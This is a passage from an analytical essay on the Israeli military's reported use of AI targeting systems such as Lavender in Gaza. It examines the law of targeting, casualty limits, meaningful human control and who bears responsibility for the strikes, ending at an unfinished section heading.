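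Israeli lawyers make a similar defence. Klonowska reports that Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan argue that the software only begins the intelligence work, and that operational, legal and intelligence authorities examine each target separately. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* (*JUSTICE*, issue 76), Mimran maintains that AI tools have not changed the principle that only a commander can decide to use force. He thinks such tools could help armies comply with the law, but he also wants commanders to understand which data a system uses, how it weighs them and where it is vulnerable. An officer ordered not to ask why Lavender chose a name would fall well short of that standard.

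These defences are right that the law doesn't require one officer to do all the checking. If another analyst had already spent an hour establishing that a man belonged to the armed wing, a final 20-second check could be lawful. But later steps make up for a brief check only if they also examine whether the target is a fighter, and a planning cell that chooses the bomb and considers the risk to neighbours may never do so. The officers said that no other human check was required for junior suspects, while Schmitt describes a check by a second intelligence officer.

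Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, takes the opposite position from Schmitt. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, she writes that such a superficial check cannot satisfy the principle of distinction "under any circumstances", even if officers used it only occasionally. Her claim is too strong for cases where someone else had already verified the target, but it fits the protocol the officers described. But in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), she concludes that facial recognition can improve the identification of individuals, depending on the conditions, and that commanders need enough time and technical knowledge to verify what software recommends.

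According to Klonowska, Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argue that nobody can carry out the duty of precaution without time to "delve deep into the target", whether or not the army uses AI. Their argument holds even if the IDF is right that Lavender is only a database, because an officer with 20 seconds could not investigate a name from a handwritten list either.

Schmitt also suggests that failing to use such tools could sometimes breach the duty of precaution, since they can reveal information an analyst would miss. This is a good argument for giving officers access to Lavender's data, but it does little to defend a protocol that didn't require them to read the intelligence.

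### Precautions before and after the review

Wolf's main contribution is to look for precautions that don't depend on the reviewing officer. An army should first find out how often its software is wrong, because otherwise it can't judge the value of any further check. The Israeli army's reported sample check counts in its favour. Repeating it after officers lowered the cut-off or widened the definition of an operative would have taken a few days of staff time, which is little for a list of tens of thousands of people.

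The duty to verify also covers finding the target. Wolf imagines an army that carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they can't tell it from civilian factories nearby. If the law required only the first step, an army could lawfully attack in a way that made that step pointless. The same reasoning applies to a house that a man may have left seven hours before the strike. Officers sometimes checked again just before an attack, so a second check was evidently feasible at least some of the time.

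A separate part of Article 57 requires attackers to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. Wolf observes that attacking a man at home "would appear to maximise" that harm. Even if some men could be reached only at home, that would support striking a particular man there only if it was true of him. If the army could have attacked him elsewhere with a similar chance of success, the law gave commanders a strong reason to wait.

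### Weighing civilian deaths against one attack

The law allows attacks on lawful targets that will kill some civilians, but it forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. That advantage has to come from the attack itself. If commanders could count the value of destroying Hamas in every strike, almost any number of deaths would seem justified. Several states say that attackers may consider a coordinated operation as a whole, but they must then count the civilians killed in every part of it.

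Neither the treaty nor customary law specifies how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify. Andersin therefore describes proportionality as a qualitative judgment that depends on context. She worries that a high confidence score could anchor a commander's thinking and make him less willing to question the recommendation.

Numbers can still help with part of the judgment. The anticipated advantage should depend on whether the target is really a fighter and really at home. Suppose each strike is expected to kill five other residents, and there is an 87% chance that the target is still there:

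civilian deaths per fighter killed = residents killed per strike ÷ (chance he is a fighter × chance he is home)

If 90% of the names are right, this gives 5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.87), or about 6 residents for each fighter. For the men added by the looser cut-off, of whom 30% are fighters, it gives about 19, not counting the men wrongly listed. An officer with a limit of 15 deaths per strike would see an estimate of 5 for either kind of strike and could approve both. A commander who knew how the list had changed would have to recognise that the second group of strikes offered only a third of the military gain for the same harm.

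The army reportedly refused to use guided bombs on junior suspects, which suggests that it placed little value on killing them. Such bombs may have been scarce, but if a man was not worth one, it is hard to see how his death could be worth the lives of 15 or 20 civilians.

### What a casualty limit decides

On one view, a limit only determines who may approve a strike. A general can't read every file, so junior officers approve attacks with low expected harm and refer the others to their superiors. American doctrine has a related concept, the "non-combatant casualty value", which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) introduces in its study of how language models choose military targets. General Gersten said he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, which fits this pattern.

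Used this way, a limit doesn't by itself make a strike lawful. An officer authorized to risk 20 civilians would still have to decide whether killing a particular man justified the 12 deaths expected in his house. Some of the reporting on Israel's orders supports this reading. After the command removed the daily limit, officers could approve any number of strikes they considered lawful, which implies they still had a legal judgment to make.

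On the other view, the limit replaced that judgment. Abraham's sources said nobody weighed the advantage against the harm case by case for junior suspects, and C. said the rules on collateral damage were the only question. If so, officers were checking whether 12 was less than 20, which is not the legal test.

A defender of the limits could reply that commanders had already done the weighing for the whole class. Armies do make some legal decisions collectively. Wolf describes the practice of declaring members of an armed group hostile, after which soldiers may attack anyone they positively identify as one. This works for distinction because membership is what makes each of them a target. Proportionality is harder to settle for a class, because the advantage of killing its members varies. A common limit can guarantee that every strike is proportionate only if:

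limit ≤ the number of civilian deaths justified by the least important target in the class

Suppose, for illustration, that killing a man who builds rockets could justify six civilian deaths and killing a man who guards a gate could justify one. Applying a limit of one to both men would keep both strikes lawful but rule out some lawful attacks on the rocket builder, while a limit of six would allow an unlawful attack on the guard. A limit of 15 or 20 could therefore replace a proportionality judgment for each strike only if killing the least important man on Lavender's list could justify that many civilian deaths. The officers' descriptions of these men make that very hard to believe.

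Halving a limit doesn't show that the old one was unlawful, because an army can choose to be stricter than the law requires, perhaps to satisfy an ally. Raising a limit because too few strikes were possible would be more troubling, since a shortage of permitted targets doesn't increase the military advantage of killing any particular target.

Refusals below the limit would be one sign that officers still used their judgment, and other IDF records could help settle which view is right:

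- The full orders would show whether an officer had to find a strike proportionate as well as keep it within the limit.
- The strike files would show whether anyone recorded the expected military advantage, and whether that entry differed from one junior suspect to the next.
- Files with estimates above the limit would show whether officers sent them to a superior, as they would if the limit only allocated authority, or simply dropped them.

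C. said that officers who had to call off an attack just moved on to another target, which suggests that they often treated the limit as final for junior suspects. But they may also have thought such men weren't worth a superior's time. The testimony supports the view that the limit replaced the weighing in many of these strikes, but can't establish that it did so throughout the army.

### Legal reasons after they become numbers

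Every army turns the law into simpler instructions, because soldiers can't consult a treaty before each decision. A rule against firing at ambulances protects the wounded even if the soldier who obeys it has never heard of the Geneva Conventions. This simplification becomes a problem when legally relevant facts can change while the instruction stays the same, and nobody has the authority or information to depart from it.

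If a real Hamas fighter lost both legs and returned home from hospital, the law would forbid attacking him as long as he didn't keep fighting, because his wounds had put him out of action. Andersin notes that facial recognition can establish who someone is but not whether he has this protection. A score based on the man's old calls and contacts would have the same weakness. Being at home all day would also make him easier to find. Under the protocol the officers described, the strike would go ahead because his voice would still be male, provided the number of relatives in his house was within the limit.

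Legal reasons sometimes stopped attacks. An officer rejected a woman's name, and a house with the whole family inside was off limits while the casualty limit was five. In both cases the protocol included a check for the relevant fact, but it had no check for whether a man was injured, had a civilian job or had left Hamas years earlier.

El Johari, in *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine*, cites Woodcock's argument that decision-support systems shape legal reasoning by filtering and weighing what people see. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians may gradually weaken if states treat probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. Software doesn't have to have this effect. The same database could alert an officer that a suspect was in hospital, which Schmitt is right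 to say a person working alone might miss. But somebody would have to decide that the alert mattered and require officers to respond to it.

Lawyers could also intervene before the software is used. Mimran calls for legal reviews of new military technology, and El Johari cites scholars who want states to repeat them as machine-learning systems change. For Lavender, that would have meant examining the training labels, and again when the army extended its targets from a few dozen commanders to every member of the armed wing. A lawyer who joined only at the planning stage, with a name, an approval and an estimate of five civilians, could confirm that five was below the limit but would need the rest of the file to learn that the man drove an ambulance.

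## Which level of reasons the strikes followed

The what-if test gives different results for different parts of the targeting process. If a man on the list had driven an ambulance instead of firing rockets, his score and the officer's check might have stayed the same. A new order from senior command, however, could have put his house off limits overnight. The table compares the five parts.

| Part of the process | Would have changed the outcome | Probably would not have | What the outcome followed | Strength of the evidence |
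|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel's nominations | Commanders want fewer targets, or the building has no recorded link to an armed group | The link is one rented office instead of a headquarters | Commander's intent, within limits set by facts about the building | Moderate on the demand for targets, weak on the program's own share |
| Lavender's scores | Officers move the cut-off, or the man's calls and contacts differ | He makes the same calls but has a civilian job | Commander's intent, through the cut-off | Moderate: six officers and a 2023 presentation, against an IDF denial |
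| The officer's review | The voice on the phone is a woman's | The man has no role in the armed wing | Orders on how to review | Moderate, and only for junior suspects early in the war |
| Strikes on homes | People return to the whole neighbourhood, raising the estimate above the limit | The house holds 20 people instead of 5, or the man has left | The estimate and the alert, even when both were wrong | Strong on the method, weak on how often it failed |
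| Casualty limits | Commanders lower the limit below the estimate | The target guards a gate instead of building rockets | Rules of engagement | Strong that the limits changed, moderate on how many strikes this decided |

All five rows rely partly on anonymous testimony, and Sylvia cautions in a RUSI commentary that outsiders can't fully judge such claims without access to the IDF's systems. The table leaves out the state's aims because the test works only for things that changed. Israel wanted to dismantle Hamas's military capabilities throughout the period the officers described. That aim must have affected the demand for targets, but the test can't isolate its effect because there was no week without it for comparison.

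### Commanders' policy, with software in its service

The experts in +972 Magazine's 2024 essay on human agency blame the destruction on deliberate human decisions. The essay quotes the IDF's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, as saying early in the war that the emphasis was on "what causes maximum damage". Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, told the magazine that AI gives militaries a rationale for an agenda they already had.

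The dates support this reading, because the strikes on junior Hamas members' homes started and stopped with the policy. The IDF tried out the Gospel in 2021, and Unit 8200 first used its tool for finding suspected militants in Gaza the same year. Yet an official who had worked on earlier operations said the IDF had not previously bombed the homes of junior members. Those strikes began after the order of 7 October. By the officers' account, the strikes stopped when commanders no longer thought junior men worth the bombs, although the army still had the programs. The comparison is imperfect, since Abraham describes Lavender as developed for this war and the software may have improved a lot after 2021.

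But the software did not always serve the policy well. Commanders wanted to kill fighters without exceeding a set number of civilian deaths. Bombing a house hours after the target had left killed no fighter, and bombing a house that held 20 people when the estimate was 5 could exceed the limit. The strikes followed the commanders' settings (the cut-off, the voice check, the limit) more closely than their aims.

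One of the essay's own experts, Mona Shtaya of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy, gives the technology a larger role. She thinks rating people as numbers helps the authorities justify killing them, and that this is why violence has increased since Israel began to rely on such systems.

### Speed and a longer list

Renic and Schwarz (2023) develop that view at length in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*. Writing about the Gospel four months before the officers described Lavender, they argued that "target expansion, not refinement" is both the purpose and the result of such systems. An operator can't see what data the program used or how its makers measured success, and people under time pressure tend to act rather than hold back. Renic and Schwarz doubted that people in this position would stay inclined, or even able, to check what they were approving. B.'s later account of his 20-second reviews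 is good evidence for their doubt about inclination.

They explain the moral side with the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied mass atrocities. In 1973 he described three processes that weaken people's restraint:

- Authorisation: people defer to an authority and act without really making a decision.
- Routinisation: the work becomes a series of small tasks, so moral questions seldom come up and the worker attends to details.
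- Dehumanisation: people stop seeing the victims as human beings to whom moral rules apply.

The testimony contains something like each of these processes. Officers had orders to accept Lavender's choices, worked through dozens of names a day, and called some of the men "garbage targets". But Kelman's theory is much older than this software, and all three processes could operate with a handwritten list, particularly authorisation, which comes from a superior. Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) itself places autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing.

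The what-if test can separate two claims in their argument. The first, which has good evidence behind it, is that the software widened the target list. Without Lavender, the same orders would have allowed strikes on thousands of junior fighters whom the commanders' staff could not name. The bombing might still have been heavy, as it was in 2014, but it would probably have hit fewer family homes.

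The evidence is weaker for the other claim, that the machines' speed displaced human judgment. Even a team of 50 would have had time for much longer reviews. Commanders decided how quickly to get through the long list of targets that the software made possible.

Schwarz writes in Tank that Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" "marginalise human agency", and according to The Conversation, systems like Lavender make killing "progressively more autonomous". This is true of the reviewing officer, but the same software gave his superiors more agency. In the old system, a general who wanted junior fighters killed needed hundreds of analysts to do the research, and any of them might have objected to a name. With a scored list, he could add thousands of people to the targets, or remove them, by changing the cutoff score.

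Renic and Schwarz conclude that systems built for speed and scale will always make restraint difficult, even for an army that wants it. That conclusion is broader than one war can support. An army could use the same data to check names more thoroughly, and Elliott thinks the programs could have been a useful starting point if the IDF had employed enough analysts to follow up each result. Still, Abraham's source A., quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, said of the software for striking men at home that "the system was built to look for them in these situations". Once engineers build such a preference into a program, officers will follow it unless somebody decides otherwise.

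### The law, through IDF directives

The IDF maintains that its strikes obey the law of war, and The Washington Times (2024) reported the IDF's statement that analysts have orders to verify each target. On this account, the strikes followed distal reasons, those furthest from the individual act, because the law guided each strike through a directive, much as the duty to rescue guided John's car.

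If so, what officers could attack should have changed only when the law or a legally relevant fact changed. The law of war was the same on 8 October as on 6 October, yet the IDF permitted many more strikes. The IDF can answer that the facts had changed. If Israel's existence was under threat, killing a fighter may have brought a greater military advantage, and the earlier limits may have been stricter than the law required. This could explain why the limit rose on 7 October, though not necessarily why it rose as far as 20. B. recalled that the limit for junior suspects fell to 5 a week later and then rose again. That is hard to explain in the same way, since nobody has suggested that a foot soldier's military importance changed with the limit.

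Elliott also doubts that lawyers had time to apply the law. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran thought 50 was close to the maximum number of lawyers assigned to the command running the war, and Elliott guesses that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. If they had divided the targets between them, the time for each would have been:

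10 lawyers × 60 minutes ÷ 36 targets ≈ 17 minutes

The IDF's lower count of 2,687 targets in five days gives about 27 minutes. Either time might be enough for a launch site that analysts already knew well, but not for a family home when it was unclear how many people were inside.

Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on Elliott's article that not every file needs a lawyer, because well-trained commanders can apply the law themselves and ask for help when unsure. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so many of the early targets were probably not urgent. Cox is right that an attack can be lawful without a lawyer's review. But without that review, officers have to apply the law themselves, and those who reviewed junior suspects described checking only the target's sex and the estimate of civilian deaths.

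The best evidence for the IDF's reading is Mimran's claim, which Elliott reports, that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software had proposed and sent them back. If that is right, legal reasons stopped some strikes. Mimran gave no numbers, and it isn't clear whether any of the rejected targets were junior suspects.

### Levels that came apart

The table fits a combination of these three readings better than any one alone. On this combined reading, the strikes followed the commanders' reasons, the procedure bypassed the officers' judgment, and legal reasons were present only as numbers. The casualty limit replaced a proportionality judgment, and a score replaced grounds for believing that a man was a fighter. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports another such number, a probability of 80%, with which Israeli target officers were apparently content.

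This reading understates how much officers used their own judgment. They had considerable freedom to add targets, and even fairly junior officers could add names to the tracking system on their own initiative. Officers also sometimes chose to check a house again before an attack, but the protocol gave them little reason or opportunity to question whether a man already on the list belonged there. The reading also overstates how far legal reasons were reduced to numbers, since a woman's voice could stop a strike without any calculation.

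The strikes also followed the commanders' reasons less closely than this reading suggests, because they could fail to serve the commanders' own aims. It is more accurate to say that strikes on junior suspects followed the commanders' settings, and that legal reasons affected those strikes only where somebody had built in a check for them. This does not describe the attacks on senior militant commanders, in which senior officers considered the particular target and accepted the expected deaths.

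### What controllers want and what really counts

Even if the strikes followed commanders' settings, whether they were under meaningful human control may depend on what counts as a reason. The philosopher Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is the reason someone acts for, usually understood as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an act, and most philosophers think such reasons are facts. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it doesn't rain, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

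People can also be wrong about which acts the facts support. An officer who bombs a house because he thinks a fighter is carrying the phone, when the fighter's brother has it, is wrong about a fact, as Alida was. A commander who correctly expects a strike on a gate guard to kill 20 civilians, and thinks killing the guard justifies those deaths, is wrong about what the facts justify. Both have motivating reasons, which they could hold at any level from the single strike to the general policy.

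Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must be about normative reasons. The idea of tracking comes from theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's, which hold people responsible if they can respond to reasons. A drug addict with irresistible cravings acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. These theories deny that she is in control, because she can't act on her good reasons to stop. Responding to motivating reasons is therefore not enough for control, and an account of meaningful control that relies on these theories must also mean normative reasons when it refers to reasons. Veluwenkamp criticises Mecacci and Santoni de Sio for describing tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which a person can have without any good reason.

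On the weaker standard, a process is under control if it does what its controllers want. A strike that kills a gate guard and 18 neighbours, when the limit is 20 bystander deaths, meets this standard but not Veluwenkamp's, because the process did not respond to a decisive reason against the strike.

Veluwenkamp separates tracking from blame, so a ruthless commander can't excuse herself by saying that her weapon failed his standard of control. A child in the house is a reason against the strike for the pilot, the officer and the general alike. If all moral reasons are shared like this, as classical utilitarians believe, we can't tell from a failure to track them whose failure it was. Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are shared, or go back to motivating reasons and lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers a third option, which is to use the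 tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible.

The comparison table shows the motivating reasons for the strikes, meaning whose orders, wishes and beliefs shaped them. It does not show whether those people had good reasons, and the law of war answers only part of that question.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, replies with the case of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has very little normative reason to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One suggestion in the literature is to fix in advance which reasons a system may consider, so that the car obeys traffic laws without evaluating its passenger's plans.

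The reply works less well for an army. We want the car to obey partly because adults are entitled to make bad decisions about their own lives, which is itself a normative reason. A commander isn't entitled to make bad decisions about the lives of the family downstairs. A better argument for the military case is that soldiers and their equipment should carry out an elected government's lawful orders even when the orders are unwise, because an army that follows only orders it agrees with is dangerous. But this argument covers only lawful orders, and whether the limits were lawful is part of the dispute. Fixing in advance which reasons count doesn't help either. The protocol for junior suspects did that, since under it officers were not to ask why Lavender had selected a man.

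Fischer and Ravizza's own condition suggests a stronger reply. In Veluwenkamp's summary, a process responds to reasons if it recognises the relevant ones in many circumstances and leads to action on some of them in at least some. The addict lacks this capacity, but a commander who sees a good reason and ignores it may still have it. Israeli commanders halved the limit for low-priority targets in November 2023, so they could change the policy, and in that sense even a wrongful policy was under their control. But they could change it only for future strikes. On the night of the strike, the commanders knew nothing about the house, and the officer had no instruction to look for a reason to spare it.

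The conclusion about the home strikes does not depend on this dispute. When a home estimated to hold 5 residents actually held 20, the strike exceeded the commanders' own limit without anyone noticing, so the process failed to track even what the commanders wanted.

### When the reasons don't settle the choice

Veluwenkamp's standard is easiest to apply when the reasons clearly favour one option, but Kozlovski argues that they often don't. On the usual view, a rational person chooses the better option, or picks at random if two options are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. It may be that neither career is better, but that doesn't make them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide the choice, and it usually wouldn't.

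More information doesn't necessarily help. Kozlovski imagines an officer deciding whether to punish soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages or negotiate with them. The officer has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could score each factor and add up the scores, but the total would be falsely precise because the factors have no common unit.

Kozlovski makes the same complaint about giving each reason a "proximity value" on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale. The complaint is a little unfair, since they say only the order of the reasons matters. But ranking the reasons can't settle a conflict between two at the same level. Proportionality is such a conflict, because a single legal rule requires the commander to compare civilian lives with military advantage and provides no unit for the comparison.

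Some of these comparisons are still easy. Suppose that every reasonable, informed commander would accept 2 expected civilian deaths to kill a certain battalion commander and would refuse 40, but could defend either choice in between. For a gate guard, this open range might run only from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they show that a casualty limit can do two very different things:

- A limit of 15 for the battalion commander falls inside the open range. It picks one defensible line out of several, much as someone might fix exactly how little hair makes a man bald. Philosophers call this precisification.
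- A limit of 15 for the guard falls far outside the range. The reasons had already settled the question against killing 15 people, and the limit permits it anyway.

Kozlovski's argument therefore does not justify the reported limits for junior suspects, but it gives some support to using a number in hard cases. A fixed limit treats similar cases alike, and a senior commander may be better able to set it than a tired officer.

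The person who sets the limit then decides every hard case below it, possibly thousands, before knowing anything about them. An officer could still decide a case himself by refusing a strike that the limit allowed, but the testimony suggests that officers seldom did this for junior suspects. Kozlovski gives the example of software that recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons also support giving it to another. The doctor can justify the choice only if she knows what trade-offs the designers built in. An officer who saw an estimate of 5 and a limit of 15 lacked that kind of knowledge, because he did not learn why the limit was 15.

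The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks instead that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it, which is how someone can make the clarinet the right career for her. This is plausible for choices about one's own life, but a commander's commitment gives the people in the house no reason to accept their deaths. Chang's view does at least require someone to take a stand on the case. Someone took a stand in approving the attack on Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, and reportedly authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill him. In strikes on junior suspects, the commander had taken a stand without ever seeing the case, and the officer who saw it was not required to take one.

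An arbitrary limit is also easier to defend if it doesn't change. If commanders raised the limit because it allowed too few strikes, they used the demand for strikes to decide cases that the moral reasons had left open.

### Whether control from above can replace the review

Even if the officer's review was weak, a defender of the Israeli procedure could argue that commanders controlled the strikes from above. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for control at a distance, but they warn against counting too much as control. They discuss the psychologist John Michon's division of driving into planning a trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the wheel and pedals. If directing any one of these were enough for control, people could count as in control while holding "very loose reins", because their plans would be carried out through processes they don't understand.

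How loosely commanders controlled the strikes depends on which errors they could see and correct. Suppose that 100 houses are each estimated to hold 5 residents besides the target, but 25 of them actually hold 20 and the other 75 hold none.

| Method | Strikes | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 15, no further check | 100 | 500 |
| Limit of 4, no further check | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 15, plus a check that finds four in five of the full houses | 80 | 100 |

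A commander who sees only the estimates cannot tell the 100 houses apart, so changing the limit can only stop all of the strikes or none of them. Checking each house would prevent 80% of the deaths and give up only 20% of the strikes. Similarly, raising Lavender's cut-off could reduce the share of wrong names on the list, but it could not show which of the remaining names was the ambulance driver's.

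Commanders knew the overall rate of some errors, including the reported 10% of names that were wrong, but from headquarters they could not see that a particular phone had changed hands or that a family had come back. Human Rights Watch found that four of the Israeli military's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations, which strict orders could not correct. Commanders also lacked some information because the army had decided to stop checking the results of strikes on junior suspects.

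Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues that human approval can become mere "nominal input", and that applying the law of war requires human judgment about the specific context. Hard proportionality cases do require that judgment, but this doesn't mean the reviewing officer had to supply all of it, or that a person had to make every factual check. A train passenger can leave the steering to others because the driver and the signals respond to whatever is on the line. Control from above works if someone or something closer to the act responds to the facts, so a weak review matters much less if another step does this.

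Elliott worries that Fire Factory, the planning program, merged target development with the choice of weapons. He thinks separate staffs should do these jobs so that those who carry out strikes don't also decide whom to kill. Cox replied that the two staffs work better together and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Either arrangement could have protected the people in a targeted house in Gaza if someone had been assigned to check who was there shortly before the attack.

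The tracking programs that alerted officers when a man came home could also have alerted them when his phone left again. Combined with an order to postpone the strike until someone had found him, this would have saved some families without requiring any moral reflection from the officer. Commanders could have ordered this, especially once American officers had warned the Israeli military that its estimates were poor.

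## Who understood the system and who answers for its strikes

Whether a commander should answer for a missing check depends partly on what he knew about the system's errors and what authority he had. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand the system and appreciate their own responsibility for it. Kozlovski points out that naming a culprit afterwards doesn't satisfy this condition. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, it was unclear whether the designers, the engineers, the safety driver, the legislators or Uber itself should answer for it. To meet the condition, the responsible person would have needed suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility.

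The theory leaves open whether that person needs expert knowledge of the system's inner logic or only needs to know how it usually behaves. For Lavender, the lower standard seems fair. Someone who knew that one name in ten was wrong, and what kinds of people were on the list by mistake, knew enough to demand a better check, even if they couldn't explain any individual score.

### Knowledge and authority in different hands

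The officers who carried out the 20-second reviews knew the reported error rate and some of its causes, such as phones that had changed hands, but not which names were wrong. Their sense of responsibility varied. B. called himself a stamp of approval, while another officer later had doubts about the names he had added to the tracking system on his own. An officer could reject a name, but he could not change what the next officer had to check.

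At least one of the builders, a source of Abraham's who had worked with the data-science team, knew that the team had labelled some civilian workers as Hamas operatives in the training data. The error rate might have hidden this flaw. A commander who read "90 percent" needed to know about it, but no public evidence shows whether anyone told him. The team could change the training labels but did not decide how the army would use the scores.

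Yossi Sariel commanded Unit 8200 and had written about such a machine in a 2021 book, so he may have had both kinds of knowledge. But the book doesn't show what he knew about Lavender's errors in October 2023, or whether he had any part in authorising its general use.

The person who accepted the list after the sample check is the most likely to have met both parts of the condition. Nobody has publicly named him, but he must have known the headline error rate and had the power to require a fuller review. His understanding of the system depends on whether he asked what the checkers had counted as correct and was told when officers lowered the cut-off. If not, he had little idea what the error rate measured.

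It is also unclear whether the commander saw the errors as his own responsibility. One source said that staff treated mistakes statistically. A commander who did so might have chosen to accept some civilian deaths in order to kill more fighters, which would be a grim way of taking responsibility. Or he might have seen errors as just a property of the machine.

The commanders who set the casualty limits needed no technical knowledge to understand that a limit of 20 would allow officers to kill civilians. They may not have understood how little anyone could tell about a particular house from the estimate. From November 2023, American officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about this. The published accounts don't identify the Israeli officers who heard the warnings, but if the commanders who set the limits did, they had both the knowledge and the authority to act from then on.

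For the strikes on junior suspects in the first weeks, the public evidence doesn't identify anyone who clearly both understood the system and answered for its strikes. Builders knew about the training labels, officers knew about the phones, and commanders had the authority. Secrecy explains some of this, because the army's records might show that one general knew everything. If nobody did, a short memo on the labels, the sample check and the moving cut-off would have given the commander most of what he needed.

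The attack on Ibrahim Biari comes closer to meeting the condition. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites press reports on how the army found him, which fill a gap in earlier accounts. An experimental audio tool analysed his intercepted calls and produced an approximate location. People within the military warned that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings, but the army went ahead with the strike. If those reports are right, the commanders who approved it knew what it would probably do, so it is easier to say who was responsible for the deaths.

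### What Microsoft could know

Companies that sell storage and computing to an army are much less directly involved in its strikes. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store and process vast numbers of intercepted phone calls. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) summarises their findings, which concerned Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

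Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it found no evidence of anyone using its services to target or harm people in Gaza. According to Al Jazeera's *Why has Microsoft cut Israel off from some of its services?*, the company acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military to help find and rescue hostages.

That earlier finding was weak evidence, because Microsoft does not look at its customers' content in such reviews. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had examined only its own business records, such as financial statements and emails. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Under its customer privacy rule, the company could see how much storage the Israeli defence ministry bought, but not what was in the files or what an analyst did with them.

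Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September it disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. His notice did not name the unit, but Lawfare, a website on national security law, identifies it as Unit 8200. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

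Microsoft gave mass surveillance as its reason for withdrawing, so it took responsibility for how a customer collected and stored data but not for any strike. The stored calls could have been used in Lavender, which reportedly drew on mass surveillance, but no published account shows that they were. The withdrawal also came almost two years after the 20-second reviews. Still, Microsoft could stop supplying the unit without a commander's permission, while a reviewing officer who disliked the protocol needed that permission to stop following it.

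### Blame, explanation and values

"Responsible" can mean several things, and the answer for each person in the chain depends on which one is at issue. Kozlovski separates three senses:

- **Accountability:** the person is a fitting target for blame or praise, because they had enough knowledge and control and have no good excuse.
- **Answerability:** the person is in a position to explain or justify the act.
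- **Attributability:** the act expresses the person's own values and commitments.

Kozlovski tests them on Herbert, an invented head of hiring who rejects an applicant called April because his software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women. Herbert can't see how it reaches its recommendations, and he has good grounds for thinking it fair because it is accredited. Drawing on work by Baum and colleagues, Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is effectively a messenger and is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses. Herbert did not know he was discriminating, he can't explain why the software rejected April, and the decision doesn't show that he is a racist.

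The reviewing officer could not see the program's reasoning either, but he had much less reason to trust it. Lavender's equivalent of accreditation was the sample check, and that check had itself found errors. Suppose an officer approves 50 names in a day, each with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent:

chance that all 50 are right = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

The officer can't tell which of the men are civilians, but he can be almost certain that some of them are. Unlike Herbert, he can't say that he didn't know he was wronging anyone, only that he didn't know whom he was wronging.

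The officer had less control than Herbert. Herbert had the final say on hiring, while the officer had orders to accept the program's choices. Those orders reduce the officer's share of the blame but don't remove it, and more of the blame belongs to whoever gave them.

On answerability, the officer does resemble Herbert, since he could explain that he had followed the protocol but not why a particular man was on the list. Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's view that software explanations, which many writers propose as the remedy, are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. The Gaza case supports that view. A bereaved family would want to know why the army accepted one wrong name in ten, or why it was willing to kill 20 civilians to kill one foot soldier. People made those decisions and could explain them without examining the program. The IDF has not published the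 orders or the sample check, so secrecy is at least as great an obstacle here as opaque software.

A single approval given under orders is poor evidence of an officer's values. A policy is better evidence of its makers' values, because they chose it for a whole class of people and could revise it. Even if commanders raised a limit only to keep up the number of strikes, that decision shows what they put first. An order issued within hours of the Hamas attack may reflect shock more than settled commitments, but an order that commanders kept or restored weeks later does not.

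### The dispute over a responsibility gap

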